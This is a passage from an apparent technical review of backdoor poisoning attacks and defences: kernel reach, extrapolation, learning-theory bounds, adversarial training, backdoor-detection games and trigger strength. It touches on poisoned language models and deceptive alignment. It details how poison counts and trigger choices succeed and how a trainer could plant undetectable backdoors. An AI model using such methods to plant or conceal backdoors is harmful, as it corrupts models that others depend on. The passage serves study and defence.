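Several poisoned examples can also make the trigger work on more new images than one example would, because each new image is more likely to resemble at least one of them in how its features respond to the trigger. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) report evidence for both effects in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*. They compared sets of 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Images whose features the trigger changed least produced a much stronger backdoor than images whose features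 it changed most. But a random set did better than either, which they attribute to its greater variety.

### One poisoned point among 402 clean ones

Hayase and Oh built a small example to show how much the choice of kernel matters. Each input has three coordinates. The first takes every whole number from −100 to 100 and represents harmless variation, such as differences between individual trucks. The second is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The third is 0 for all 402 clean points, and the trigger adds 1 to it. The training set also contains one poisoned point with first coordinate 0, second coordinate −1 and the label +1.

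One experiment compared the NTK of a three-layer ReLU network with the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖/σ), with the length scale σ set to about 6.33 to match the NTK at short distances. Each kernel was trained with the trigger size that suited it best, which was full size for the Laplace kernel and only 0.000001 for the NTK. When the full trigger was then added to the 201 clean points of the second class, the NTK model gave all of them the attacker's label, and the Laplace model only one. That one must be the poisoned training example, since adding the full trigger to the clean point it was made from reproduces it, and the model fits it exactly. The Laplace model therefore memorised its poisoned example without acquiring a backdoor that worked on any new input.

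A smaller calculation shows where the difference comes from. It uses the formula for the reach and the simpler two-layer NTK without bias terms, and its only two clean points are the untriggered versions of the poisoned point and the test point. Including the other 400 clean points would change the exact numbers.

| Distance from the poisoned point | Laplace, full training trigger | NTK, full training trigger | NTK, tiny training trigger |
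|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 1.6 |

The Laplace kernel's reach has already fallen to the threshold of ½ at the nearest neighbour. Its plain similarity falls more slowly and is still 0.21 at a distance of 10. But the clean point directly below the test point is nearly as similar to the poisoned point as the test point is, so almost no similarity is left after subtracting what the clean data determine. In this example, clean data protect the owner because they are close to the new input, not because they outnumber the poison.

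Under the NTK, a poisoned training point's influence levels off with distance instead of falling to zero, because each ReLU neuron is active on an entire half of the input space. As the test point moves away along the first coordinate, its angle to the poisoned point approaches 90 degrees, and about half of the neurons active at the poisoned point are still active at the test point. Training on the poisoned point changes how those neurons respond to the trigger coordinate, and that change also applies at the distant test point.

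Hayase and Oh conjecture that the NTK gives a training point more influence over inputs as they become more distant. This is true of plain similarity. For a training point of length 1 and an input that lies a distance *s* away at right angles to it, the two-layer kernel equals

2(1 − arctan(*s*)/π) + *s*/π.

This is 2 at *s* = 0, dips to 1.82 at *s* = 1 and then rises to 4.25 at *s* = 10. However, the reach in the table falls with distance because the clean points' similarities grow too. For the NTK, the reach only has to stay above ½, and it does with the tiny training trigger.

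### Two kernels with the same functions

These results seem to conflict with a theorem that the two kernels are nearly equivalent. Geifman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, showed that the two kernels have the same eigenfunctions for fully connected ReLU networks when all inputs have length 1 and so lie on a sphere. For two-layer networks, the eigenvalues of both kernels also decrease with frequency at the same rate, so their function spaces contain the same functions. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, extended this result to networks of any depth.

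The theorem covers only inputs on the sphere, but the clean points in the three-dimensional example range in length from about 1 to about 100. Length affects the two kernels differently. Multiplying an input by ten multiplies its bias-free NTK similarity to every other input by ten, whereas the Laplace kernel depends only on the distance between inputs. Geifman and colleagues found that this difference hardly mattered on real data after suitable normalisation, but they compared the kernels on ordinary prediction tasks, with no trigger added to the test inputs.

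Even on the sphere, two kernels with the same function space can make different predictions, because kernel regression picks the fit with the smallest norm and the kernels can assign different norms to the same function. Chen and Xu's theorem holds for Laplace kernels of any length scale, so they all share one function space on the sphere. But when the length scale is very short, the prediction for an input follows the nearest training example, as Hayase and Oh note, so a single poisoned point affects only predictions very close to it. A longer length scale extends its effect. The theorem therefore does not determine how well a backdoor works on new inputs.

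Hayase and Oh also compared the kernels on CIFAR-10 trucks and deer, using poisoned images designed separately for each kernel. One poisoned image gave the NTK model a 100% attack success rate on the images used for the design, while ten gave the Laplace model only 11%. Both models had 93% clean accuracy. Hayase and Oh take this to mean that the Laplace kernel cannot learn the backdoor without getting clean images wrong.

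That conclusion may be too strong, since the search may have missed poisoned images that would work. The comparison also may not isolate the effect of distance, because the two kernels differ in another way. Hayase and Oh's method normally takes its NTK from a trained convolutional network, which has learned features of trucks and deer, while a standard Laplace kernel compares images pixel by pixel. The three-dimensional example is clearer evidence that a local kernel limits how far the effect of poison extends, and the CIFAR-10 result is consistent with that.

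### From the kernel to a trained network

A large reach under the kernel matters in practice only if trained networks behave the same way. Hayase and Oh tested whether they do by training a WideResNet, a convolutional network with about ten million parameters, on the poisoned images they had designed for its kernel. For comparison, they trained the same type of network on ordinary poisoned images, made by adding the full trigger to randomly chosen images of trucks. The table gives attack success rates on new images with the striped trigger.

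| Poisoned images | Designed, kernel model | Designed, trained network | Ordinary, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

Under the kernel, one poisoned image is enough to make the trigger work on most new trucks. In the trained network, the same image has little effect, and the trigger works on 11.0% of new trucks, compared with 5.5% without poisoning. The gap between kernel and network narrows quickly as the number of poisoned images grows, and is under six percentage points at thirty images. Ordinary poisoned images also work on new trucks, but it takes 300 of them to reach a success rate of 89.3%.

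With a single poisoned image, the network's success rate was even lower on the images used in the design (0.2%) than on new ones, so the weak result does not come from a failure to generalise to new images. With ten poisoned images, the rate was 65.2% on the design images and 72.1% on new ones. Hayase and Oh suggest that a network's predictions are harder to change close to its training points. The large drop in success occurs between the kernel and the network, so it reflects a failure of premise 5 and does not support premise 4.

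The kernel in these experiments came from the network after training on clean data. To see how much that mattered, Hayase and Oh designed ten poisoned images using other kernels and trained the network on them:

| Kernel used for the design | Attack success rate on the trained network |
|---|---|
| Network after training | 72.1% |
| Infinitely wide network | 23.1% |
| Same network at its random start | 11.3% |

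All three sets worked well on the kernels they were designed for. But on the network, the set designed with the infinite-width kernel did barely better than ten ordinary poisoned images, which reached 21.3%. The infinite-width theory is right that poison can spread to new inputs, but it is therefore a poor guide to which poisoned examples will affect them in this network. The network's own kernel became a much better guide after one pass through the clean data and kept improving until training converged. This suggests that learned features, which the infinite-width kernel leaves out, largely determine how much a poisoned example affects new inputs.

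The trigger and the network also make a difference. With the checkered patch, ten designed images achieved a success rate of only 36.0% and thirty achieved 65.5%, compared with 9.8% and 20.6% for ordinary ones. Hayase and Oh then used the striped trigger on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and trained it to tell two classes of ImageNet photographs apart. Starting from random weights, the network learned the backdoor from very little poison. One ordinary poisoned image raised the success rate from 10% to 46%. A network that had already learned from the full ImageNet collection was more resistant:

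| Ordinary poisoned images | ConvNeXt from random weights | ConvNeXt with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 46% | 0% |
| 3 | 78% | 16% |
| 10 | 94% | 74% |
| 30 | 96% | 92% |

Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so small differences mean little. Still, pretraining seems to delay the backdoor rather than prevent it, since the advantage has nearly gone by thirty images. One possible reason for the delay is that a pretrained network already has features that separate the two classes well, so a single odd example changes it less.

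### What networks do far from their data

Research on extrapolation offers another way to test premise 4, because it examines how networks behave on inputs unlike their training data. The classic result for ReLU networks is that they extrapolate linearly. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved this for two-layer networks in the kernel regime. Along any direction from the origin, the output approaches a linear function, and the error in its slope shrinks like 1/*t* at distance *t*. In their experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the output became almost exactly linear just outside the range of the training data.

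Linear extrapolation can continue the clean pattern correctly only under demanding conditions. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network recovers a linear target function everywhere if it is trained on enough examples, covering every direction from the origin. When they held one input coordinate constant during training, the networks extrapolated much less accurately, even though the target was still linear. Xu and colleagues relate this to spurious correlations, such as when camels appear only in deserts in a collection of photographs.

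A trigger direction resembles that constant coordinate. If clean photographs hardly vary along the trigger direction, they do little to determine the network's slope there. Without poison, the slope comes from the training procedure's bias and may well be too small to matter, as the low success rates in that case suggest. When the training set includes the attacker's examples, they provide most of the information about that direction, so a linear continuation extends the attacker's pattern instead of the clean one.

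These results need some care when applied to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. An attacker cannot move a photograph arbitrarily far from the data, and a faint pattern moves it only a little. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, also points out that shifting all the inputs changes the relations between their NTK features, and finds that extrapolation close to the origin is quadratic instead of linear. Subtracting the average image from every photograph, a routine step, could therefore affect how the network treats a trigger.

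Smooth activation functions do not necessarily prevent linear growth. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reproduce *x*² between −3 and 3, using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that Hayase and Oh's WideResNet also uses. In 14 of 15 networks, the output grew without limit on both sides. One of their GELU networks gave about 1,100 at *x* = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

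Layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer to a standard mean and spread, does stop this growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU network keeps *k*(*x*, *x*) at or below a constant *C*. Since |*f*(*x*)| ≤ ‖*f*‖ √*k*(*x*, *x*) for every function in the kernel's space, the absolute value of the kernel regression fit *f* never exceeds √*C* ‖*f*‖. Without layer normalisation, the expected output is unbounded for some training sets. In the paper's experiments with two-layer networks of 128 neurons per layer, the ordinary network continued the trend at the edge of its data, while the outputs of the normalised versions soon levelled off.

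However, a limit on the output does not rule out a backdoor, because the network fits the poisoned labels and so the limit cannot be lower than the output the attacker wants. Layer normalisation might reduce the reach of a poisoned example by removing the NTK's growth with input length, but Ziomek and colleagues did not study poisoned data. The ConvNeXt results give little reason to expect this, since that architecture uses layer normalisation throughout and one ordinary poisoned image was enough to backdoor nearly half of the test images.

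Deep networks with high-dimensional inputs often extrapolate differently, with predictions that drift towards a constant. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets with three loss functions. As test inputs became less like the training data, predictions generally moved towards the best prediction a model could make while ignoring its input. For a classifier, this means giving each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training set.

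Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the size of the network's internal features. The features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well with the next layer's weights than those of familiar inputs, and they shrink as they pass through the network. The output then depends mainly on the bias terms, which are the same for every input. Rocha and colleagues reconcile this with linear growth by pointing to differences between the networks, and expect unlimited growth from those with few inputs, an unrestricted numerical output and no normalisation. However, the drift probably doesn't require normalisation, because Kang and colleagues found similar patterns in networks without it.

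Neither kind of extrapolation is quite what premise 4 requires. A network whose output drifts to a constant becomes less certain what the image shows, instead of continuing to recognise a truck. This could still help an owner who allows the model to abstain. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. As noise in CIFAR-10 images increased, the predicted rewards moved towards their averages, which were −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, so the model abstained more often.

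A planted trigger is unlikely to set off this caution, because the poisoned examples have made it familiar. If training has aligned the network's weights with the trigger, the features of a triggered image need not shrink, even when the image looks unusual. Kang and colleagues did not test backdoors, but they found two exceptions that fit this explanation. Adversarial examples made from handwritten digits had larger features than the originals, and the predictions moved further from the constant. The same happened in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces when they added speckled noise to the photographs. The predicted ages rose, perhaps because the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

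## What learning theory guarantees about triggered inputs

The calculations and experiments so far concern particular kernels and networks. Learning theory offers guarantees that hold for every model in a large class, whatever its implicit bias. In the standard framework, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, inputs come from a distribution *D* and have true labels *h*\*(*x*). With enough training examples, the learned classifier *ĥ* satisfies

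Pr[ *ĥ*(*x*) ≠ *h*\*(*x*) ] ≤ ε for *x* drawn from *D*,

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. The guarantee holds for any *D*, but an input counts towards the error only as often as *D* produces it.

When triggered inputs make up a share *q* of *D*, the error rate on them can be as high as ε/*q*, up to 100%. If one photograph in a million carries the patch, a classifier can get every such photograph wrong and add only 0.0001 percentage points to its test error. If *D* never produces the patch, the bound does not restrict how the classifier labels patched photographs.

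### When the poison is part of the training distribution

The owner of a poisoned training set is not sampling from *D*. A share ρ of the examples, the poison fraction, consists of triggered inputs with the attacker's label, and only the rest come from *D*. The PAC guarantee applies equally well to this mixture. Its total error is

total error = (1 − ρ) × clean error + ρ × triggered error,

where a patched truck now counts as an error if the network does *not* call it a deer. Since the clean error cannot be negative,

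triggered error ≤ total error / ρ.

| Poison fraction | Total error | Highest possible triggered error | Lowest possible attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 50% | 50% |

The last column assumes that all the poisoned examples come from classes other than the attacker's target class. A network that generalises well enough from a poisoned training set must therefore have learned the backdoor. An owner who tests it on a random portion of the collected data would see a low error, partly because the backdoor works.

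*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this bound for predicted probabilities, with an extra term for the overlap between clean and triggered inputs. If some clean photographs look like triggered ones, the best prediction for the mixture of the two is a compromise between the true label and the attacker's.

The bound is useless when the total error exceeds the poison fraction. Souly and colleagues used poison fractions smaller than any language model's error in predicting text, so the bound does not predict the backdoors they planted.

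Manoj and Blum treat the poisoned examples as a separate sample, which avoids dividing by ρ. Their result uses the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight-line boundaries in a plane can produce all eight labellings of three points that don't lie on one line, but not all sixteen labellings of any four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

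A classifier that fits every training label has zero error on the poisoned training examples. To guarantee an error of at most ε on new triggered inputs with probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker needs a number of poisoned examples proportional to (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε. This number does not depend on how many clean examples there are, so the poisoned fraction can be arbitrarily small if the training set is large enough.

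This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, but the theory greatly overestimates how many are needed. ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the theory would require billions of poisoned examples, while 250 were enough in practice. One reason is that the guarantee covers every classifier that fits the data, including those that memorise each poisoned example separately. If training tends to produce classifiers that treat all patched trucks alike, far fewer examples may be enough, and this implicit bias then helps the attacker.

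### Memorization capacity

Whether a backdoor is possible at all depends on how much freedom a class of classifiers has left after it fits the clean data. Manoj and Blum call this freedom *memorization capacity*. A class can memorise *k* irrelevant sets on top of the true classifier *h*\* if there are *k* separate, nonempty sets of inputs *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ such that, for every choice of labels *b*₁, …, *b*ₖ, some classifier in the class

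- gives the label *b*ᵢ to every input in *X*ᵢ, and
- agrees with *h*\* with probability 1 on inputs drawn from *D*.

The memorization capacity is the largest *k* for which this is possible, and it never exceeds the VC dimension. For backdoors, the relevant sets are those an allowed trigger can produce, such as the set of all patched trucks.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor exists if and only if this capacity is at least 1. When it is, some classifier labels all clean photographs correctly and all patched trucks "deer", so it fits the poisoned training set without error. With enough examples, any other classifier that fits the set must also label most clean photographs correctly and most patched trucks "deer". With a capacity of *k*, the attacker can plant *k* backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

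To prove the converse, suppose an attack can make both its clean error and its triggered error as small as the attacker likes. If *D* produced patched trucks with positive probability, labelling them "deer" would cause a fixed amount of clean error, which contradicts the assumption. So *D* produces them with probability zero. The class contains both *h*\* and the backdoored classifier, which give patched trucks opposite labels, so the capacity is at least 1.

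If clean data occupies only *s* of the *d* input dimensions, a linear classifier's capacity is at least *d* − *s*. If CIFAR-10 photographs lay exactly in the 216 dimensions that hold 95% of their variance, a linear classifier would have room for at least 3,072 − 216 = 2,856 backdoors. Each would use a different direction that the clean data doesn't occupy, as in the earlier linear example.

The capacity is zero if the clean data fill the space. For example, suppose the classifiers are linear with boundaries through the origin, and the inputs fill a convex region, with positive probability in every small ball inside it. Any tilt of the boundary of *h*\* then misclassifies a wedge of the region that has positive probability under *D*. Only *h*\* makes no clean errors, so a backdoor would cause errors on clean data, provided that triggered inputs stay within the region.

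However, the theorem only rules out attacks that need the clean error to be arbitrarily small, and a real attacker only needs it to be small enough that the model's owner doesn't notice. If patched trucks make up 0.01% of *D*, labelling all of them "deer" raises a classifier's clean error by only 0.01 percentage points. Real photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so their memorization capacity might be low by this strict definition even when a backdoor would reduce accuracy very little.

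Data that cover the whole space don't always reduce the capacity to zero, either. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true classifier changes class once, and the owner's class of functions allows up to 11 changes. The capacity is then at least 5, because each memorised point uses two of the ten remaining changes and has probability zero. These memorised points are the narrow spikes of the simplex example. A trigger could exploit them only by turning every input into one of a few particular points, which is more like replacing the photograph than putting a patch on it.

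A limit on smoothness reduces what a class can memorise. Manoj and Blum's earlier result about margins is an example, and their proof takes one line. Suppose a linear classifier with weight vector *w* gives a clean truck an output of −1 or less and the patched truck an output of +1 or more. The trigger must then move the output by at least 2, so

‖*w*‖ ≥ 2 / (trigger length).

A trigger no longer than the margin γ therefore needs a weight vector of length at least 2/γ, twice the permitted 1/γ.

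### Training that refuses to fit the poison

The owner can also enforce consistency around each training example. Manoj and Blum define the *robust loss* of a classifier as the share of examples that it gets wrong when an opponent may apply any trigger from an agreed set:

robust loss = average over (*x*, *y*) of max over triggers of 1[ *ĥ*(patch(*x*)) ≠ *y* ].

The bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *Adversarial training* is meant to minimise this loss by searching for the worst change to each example and training on the changed version.

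A poisoned training set makes the robust loss hard to reduce. The clean examples require the label "truck" for trucks with any allowed trigger, while the poisoned examples require "deer" for trucks with the attacker's trigger. No classifier can meet both requirements on new trucks as well as on the training trucks. Manoj and Blum prove that if the owner knows the set of possible triggers, can minimise the robust loss and has enough data, then either the loss will be low and the classifier will resist the backdoor, or the loss will stay high and the owner can reject the training set as corrupted.

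They tried this on MNIST with a small convolutional network and an X-shaped trigger in the top left corner. The trigger changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the adversarial training covered all changes up to that size. These are the results when the attacker's label was the digit 0:

| Poison fraction | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Training error, adversarial training | Robust loss on training data, adversarial training |
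|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 17% | 24% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 33% | 41% |

With adversarial training, the training error exceeded the poison fraction by only two or three percentage points, which is about the error without poison, so the network left nearly all the poisoned labels unfitted. With ordinary training, the training error was 1% at every poison fraction because the network fitted the poison. Premise 3 predicts that the network will leave the poison unfitted, but here the owner had to impose that outcome through the training objective.

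At 5% poison, adversarial training raised clean test error from 1% to 3%. The warning signal was also weak at that fraction, since a robust loss of 13% looks suspicious only to an owner who knows that clean data would give about 9%. The network was small, the task was easy, and the trigger was among the changes that the training covered. Manoj and Blum also point out that their theorems do not automatically extend to deep learning, because their kind of argument doesn't explain why neural networks generalise.

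A further theorem covers filtering, which means deleting suspicious examples before the final training run. If at most a third of the training set is poisoned and the owner can filter it well enough, minimising the robust loss on the remaining examples gives a classifier that resists all the allowed triggers.

The converse also holds, with slightly different limits on the poison fraction. An owner with a robust learning method can split the data at random into two halves, train a classifier on each, and delete the examples in the other half that it misclassifies. A robust classifier still classifies a patched truck as a truck, so its predictions differ from the false labels on most of the poisoned examples. Any method that resists every allowed trigger can therefore also be used to find most of the poison. The equivalence concerns how much data the owner needs, and the computation may still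 be impractical.

### Which directions and sizes succeed

Wang and colleagues ask which triggers work best when the training data are drawn from a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Their attacker picks a random share ρ of the examples, shifts each of those inputs by the same vector η, and gives them all the same label. They call the attack successful if, as the training set grows, the error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks at least as fast as a clean model's error.

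The overlap term in their bound depends on how often clean inputs differ from their class average by more than a quarter of the trigger's length, measured along the trigger direction. For a trigger 12 standard deviations long, this term can add up to 0.27 to the triggered error. At 16 standard deviations, it can add at most about 0.006. Both figures assume normally distributed data, 1% poison, a trigger at right angles to the difference between the classes, and error measured as the absolute difference between probabilities.

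Because a trigger's length matters relative to the standard deviation of the clean data in its direction, an attacker with a fixed trigger length does best in the direction where the clean data vary least. Wang and colleagues prove this for normally distributed data. They also prove that the squared length has to grow in proportion to ln *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. Increasing *n* from ten thousand to a hundred million doubles ln *n*, so the necessary length grows by about 41%.

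This growth comes from how success is defined, not from clean data protecting the owner. For a trigger of fixed length and a fixed poison fraction, the overlap term stays the same as *n* grows, while a clean model's error keeps falling. The attack is judged against that error, so it eventually counts as a failure even though it has not become any weaker.

If the clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any nonzero length along that direction succeeds. This theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data. It assumes that the learner does as well on the poisoned mixture as it would on clean data, which for a very small trigger means that it can eventually separate inputs that are very close together. The earlier two-truck calculation shows that a small enough trigger still fails with a finite training set and a ridge.

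Wang and colleagues checked the predictions on simulated data with 100 training points and 20% poison. Each class formed a cloud in the plane. The two clouds were separated only horizontally, and each was also more spread out in that direction. The error on triggered inputs fell as the trigger got longer and was lowest for a vertical trigger. The vertical direction had the smallest variance and was also at right angles to the class difference, so the simulation can't show which property explains the low error. On CIFAR-10, a residual network labelled 87% of patched images as the attacker wanted when the patch had a pixel value of 15 out of 255, and 99% when the value was 30.

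The theory does not settle what happens when the poison fraction shrinks towards zero. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the answer depends on both the data and the learning method, and give nearest-neighbour classification as an example. If a classifier takes a majority vote among the 101 closest training examples, 50 poisoned examples cannot form a majority on their own, however distinctive their trigger is. Clean examples can therefore outvote poisoned ones in this method, unlike in a network that fits every label.

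### A backdoor planted by the trainer

All these results assume that the attacker changes only the data. But someone who trains a model for others can also train it honestly and then alter the finished network so that it answers differently on a secret trigger. The smoothness argument does not protect against this, because premises 1 and 3 describe what training does with the data, and the customer may receive a network that training alone would never have produced.

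ARC cites a theorem by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) that, under cryptographic assumptions, some planted backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient method, even with full access to the model, although a defender can remove them without detecting them if the model is smooth enough.

That theorem concerns a defender who inspects the model without knowing which input to suspect. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether a particular input activates a backdoor. They define it as a game:

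1. The attacker chooses a distribution *D* and an original function *f* from a class *F* of functions with outputs 0 and 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker sees *x*\* and chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It must differ from *f* at *x*\*, and on at most a share ε of the inputs that *D* produces.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender has to tell which it is.

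The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs from *D*, but doesn't know *f* in advance. The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that nearly always agree and use an input on which they differ, and nothing would distinguish the original from the backdoored version. The trigger also has to be drawn after the attacker has chosen *f*. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already has an exception at *x*\* and "backdoor" it by removing that exception.

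For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best possible probability of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) × ε) ),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender's chance of winning approaches 1 if and only if ε is small compared with 1/VC(*F*). In other words, the backdoor has to affect a small enough share of ordinary inputs, and the more flexible the class, the smaller that share must be.

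The defender wins by learning the function again. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the suspect function's answer. With about 1/(5ε) random inputs, the chance that any of them falls where *f* and *f*\* disagree is at most one in five. If none does, the prediction depends only on the original function's behaviour. The defender repeats this many times with new inputs and takes a majority vote, so samples that contain a disagreement are unlikely to decide the result.

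With enough repetitions, the defender's chance of losing is provably at most about 15 × VC(*F*) × ε. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, that is 1.5%. For ε of one in ten thousand, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A better strategy wouldn't help much when ε is as large as 1/VC(*F*). The attacker can then spread *D* evenly over a set of points that the class can label in every possible way, and flip only the trigger's label. Since every labelling is possible, the labels of the other points carry no information about the trigger's correct label.

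Christiano and colleagues describe relearning as a form of regularisation. A backdoor that affects very few inputs makes the function "strange", and the defender replaces it with a more normal function that behaves similarly. This is close to the original intuition behind the smoothness argument, but the defender has to do the averaging deliberately, using new examples that almost never contain the trigger. A training set full of poisoned examples lacks this advantage because many of its examples contain the trigger.

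The guarantee also depends on triggered inputs coming from *D*. If *D* contains only ordinary photographs, a patched truck is not a typical draw from it, so the relearned model's answer depends on how the model extrapolates. This is the same problem as in premise 4. ARC raises a similar doubt about deceptive alignment, because training a new model from scratch might reproduce the deceptive behaviour.

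The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class that can be PAC learned in polynomial time also has a polynomial-time defence, because the defender can use the learning method to make the prediction. The converse is false, at least in a standard idealised model of computation where programs can query a shared random function. In that model, they construct a class of random-looking functions that has a polynomial-time defence but can't be learned in polynomial time. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored version that agrees with the original on most inputs.

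A defence can also be faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 1/2^*k* of them reach any given leaf that is *k* tests deep. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 1/2⁵⁰. To differ on so few inputs, the original and backdoored trees must together apply at least 50 tests to the trigger. The original tree applies 25 or more tests to a random input with probability at most 1,000/2²⁵, or about 0.003%. The backdoored tree therefore almost certainly applies more than 25 to the trigger, so the defender only has to count the tests and reject the input if there are 25 or more.

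For more powerful classes, there may be no efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can backdoor some polynomial-size Boolean circuits so well that an efficient defender does only negligibly better than guessing at detecting the backdoor. The original and backdoored circuits differ on a single input, and the defender fails even when given that input. ARC considers Boolean circuits essentially as expressive as neural networks. It thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise backdoor by accident; a dishonest trainer, however, could build one on purpose. The defender could easily detect the backdoor with the secret key used to build it, but a dishonest trainer would have no reason to share the key.

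## How trigger strength and data dimension change the backdoor

An attacker can use a different trigger strength in the poisoned examples than at test time. For example, a sticker on a road sign can only be so large, but the sticker in the training photographs can be any size. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) shows that for linear classifiers, a stronger training trigger plants a stronger backdoor only up to a point. Its theory also covers datasets with about as many dimensions as examples, where random errors in the fitted weights don't average out.

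### The model and its two alignments

Inputs have *d* coordinates and belong to two equally common classes. Deer, with the label +1, form a Gaussian cloud centred on a vector μ. Trucks, with the label −1, form a cloud of the same shape centred on −μ. The attacker picks trucks that make up a share ρ of the whole training set, adds *s**u* to each, and relabels them "deer". Here *u* is a direction of length 1 and *s* is the training strength. The classifier answers "deer" when *w* · *x* is positive, and training chooses the weights *w* that minimise

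(1/*n*) Σᵢ *L*(*y*ᵢ *w* · *x*ᵢ) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖².

The loss *L* is convex, such as the squared loss ½(1 − *z*)² or the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−*z*)). The dimension *d* and the number of examples *n* grow together at a fixed ratio κ = *d*/*n*. The theory assumes that the trigger direction is almost at right angles to both μ and the product of the covariance matrix and μ. Nearly all random directions satisfy this in high dimensions, and Flynn and colleagues argue that typical patches do too.

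Two numbers then describe the trained classifier. The *clean alignment* μ · *w* is its average output for a deer, and minus that is its average output for a truck. The *trigger alignment* *u* · *w* is the amount by which a trigger of strength 1 raises the output. If σ is the standard deviation of the output within a class, and the test trigger has strength *t*, then

clean accuracy = Φ( clean alignment / σ ),

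attack success rate = Φ( (*t* × trigger alignment − clean alignment) / σ ),

where Φ is again the normal distribution function.

### Why attack success peaks

With the squared loss, the trigger alignment is

*As* / (*B* + *Cs*²),

where *A*, *B* and *C* are positive constants that do not depend on *s*. It rises until *s* = √(*B*/*C*), where it equals *A*/(2√(*BC*)), and then falls towards zero.

The constants are simple if the data have variance 1 in every direction, there are fewer dimensions than examples, and the ridge is negligible:

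*A* = ρ(1 + 2(1 − ρ)‖μ‖²), *B* = 1 + ‖μ‖², *C* = ρ(1 + (1 − ρ)‖μ‖²).

For ‖μ‖ = 2 and 5% poison, they are 0.43, 5 and 0.24. The peak is at *s* = 4.6, where the trigger alignment is 0.196. The table applies the formulas to a dataset with three examples per dimension (κ = ⅓).

| Training strength | Trigger alignment | Clean alignment | Clean accuracy | Attack success, test strength 5 | Attack success, test strength as in training |
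|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.720 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.732 | 90.3% | 49.3% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.195 | 0.759 | 91.1% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.779 | 92.7% | 47.2% | 90.6% |
| 20 | 0.085 | 0.788 | 93.7% | 24.1% | 96.2% |

A weak training trigger is hard to distinguish from the natural variation of clean trucks, so the classifier gives it little weight. The classifier can fit a very strong trigger with a small weight, because it needs a trigger alignment of only about 1.8/*s* to raise a patched truck's output from about −0.8 to the target of +1.

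The earlier calculation, which used a single trigger coordinate and held the rest of the model fixed, gives a curve of the same shape. It peaks where ρ*s*² equals the variance along the trigger, which happens at *s* = 4.5 in this example. Letting the other weights adjust therefore changes the peak very little.

The backdoor persists through the decline after the peak. A classifier trained with a trigger of strength 20 resists three quarters of the triggers of strength 5, but a trigger of strength 20 still works 96% of the time. Smoothness gives some protection, but only against triggers weaker than the one in the training set, because the fit is only as steep as that trigger requires.

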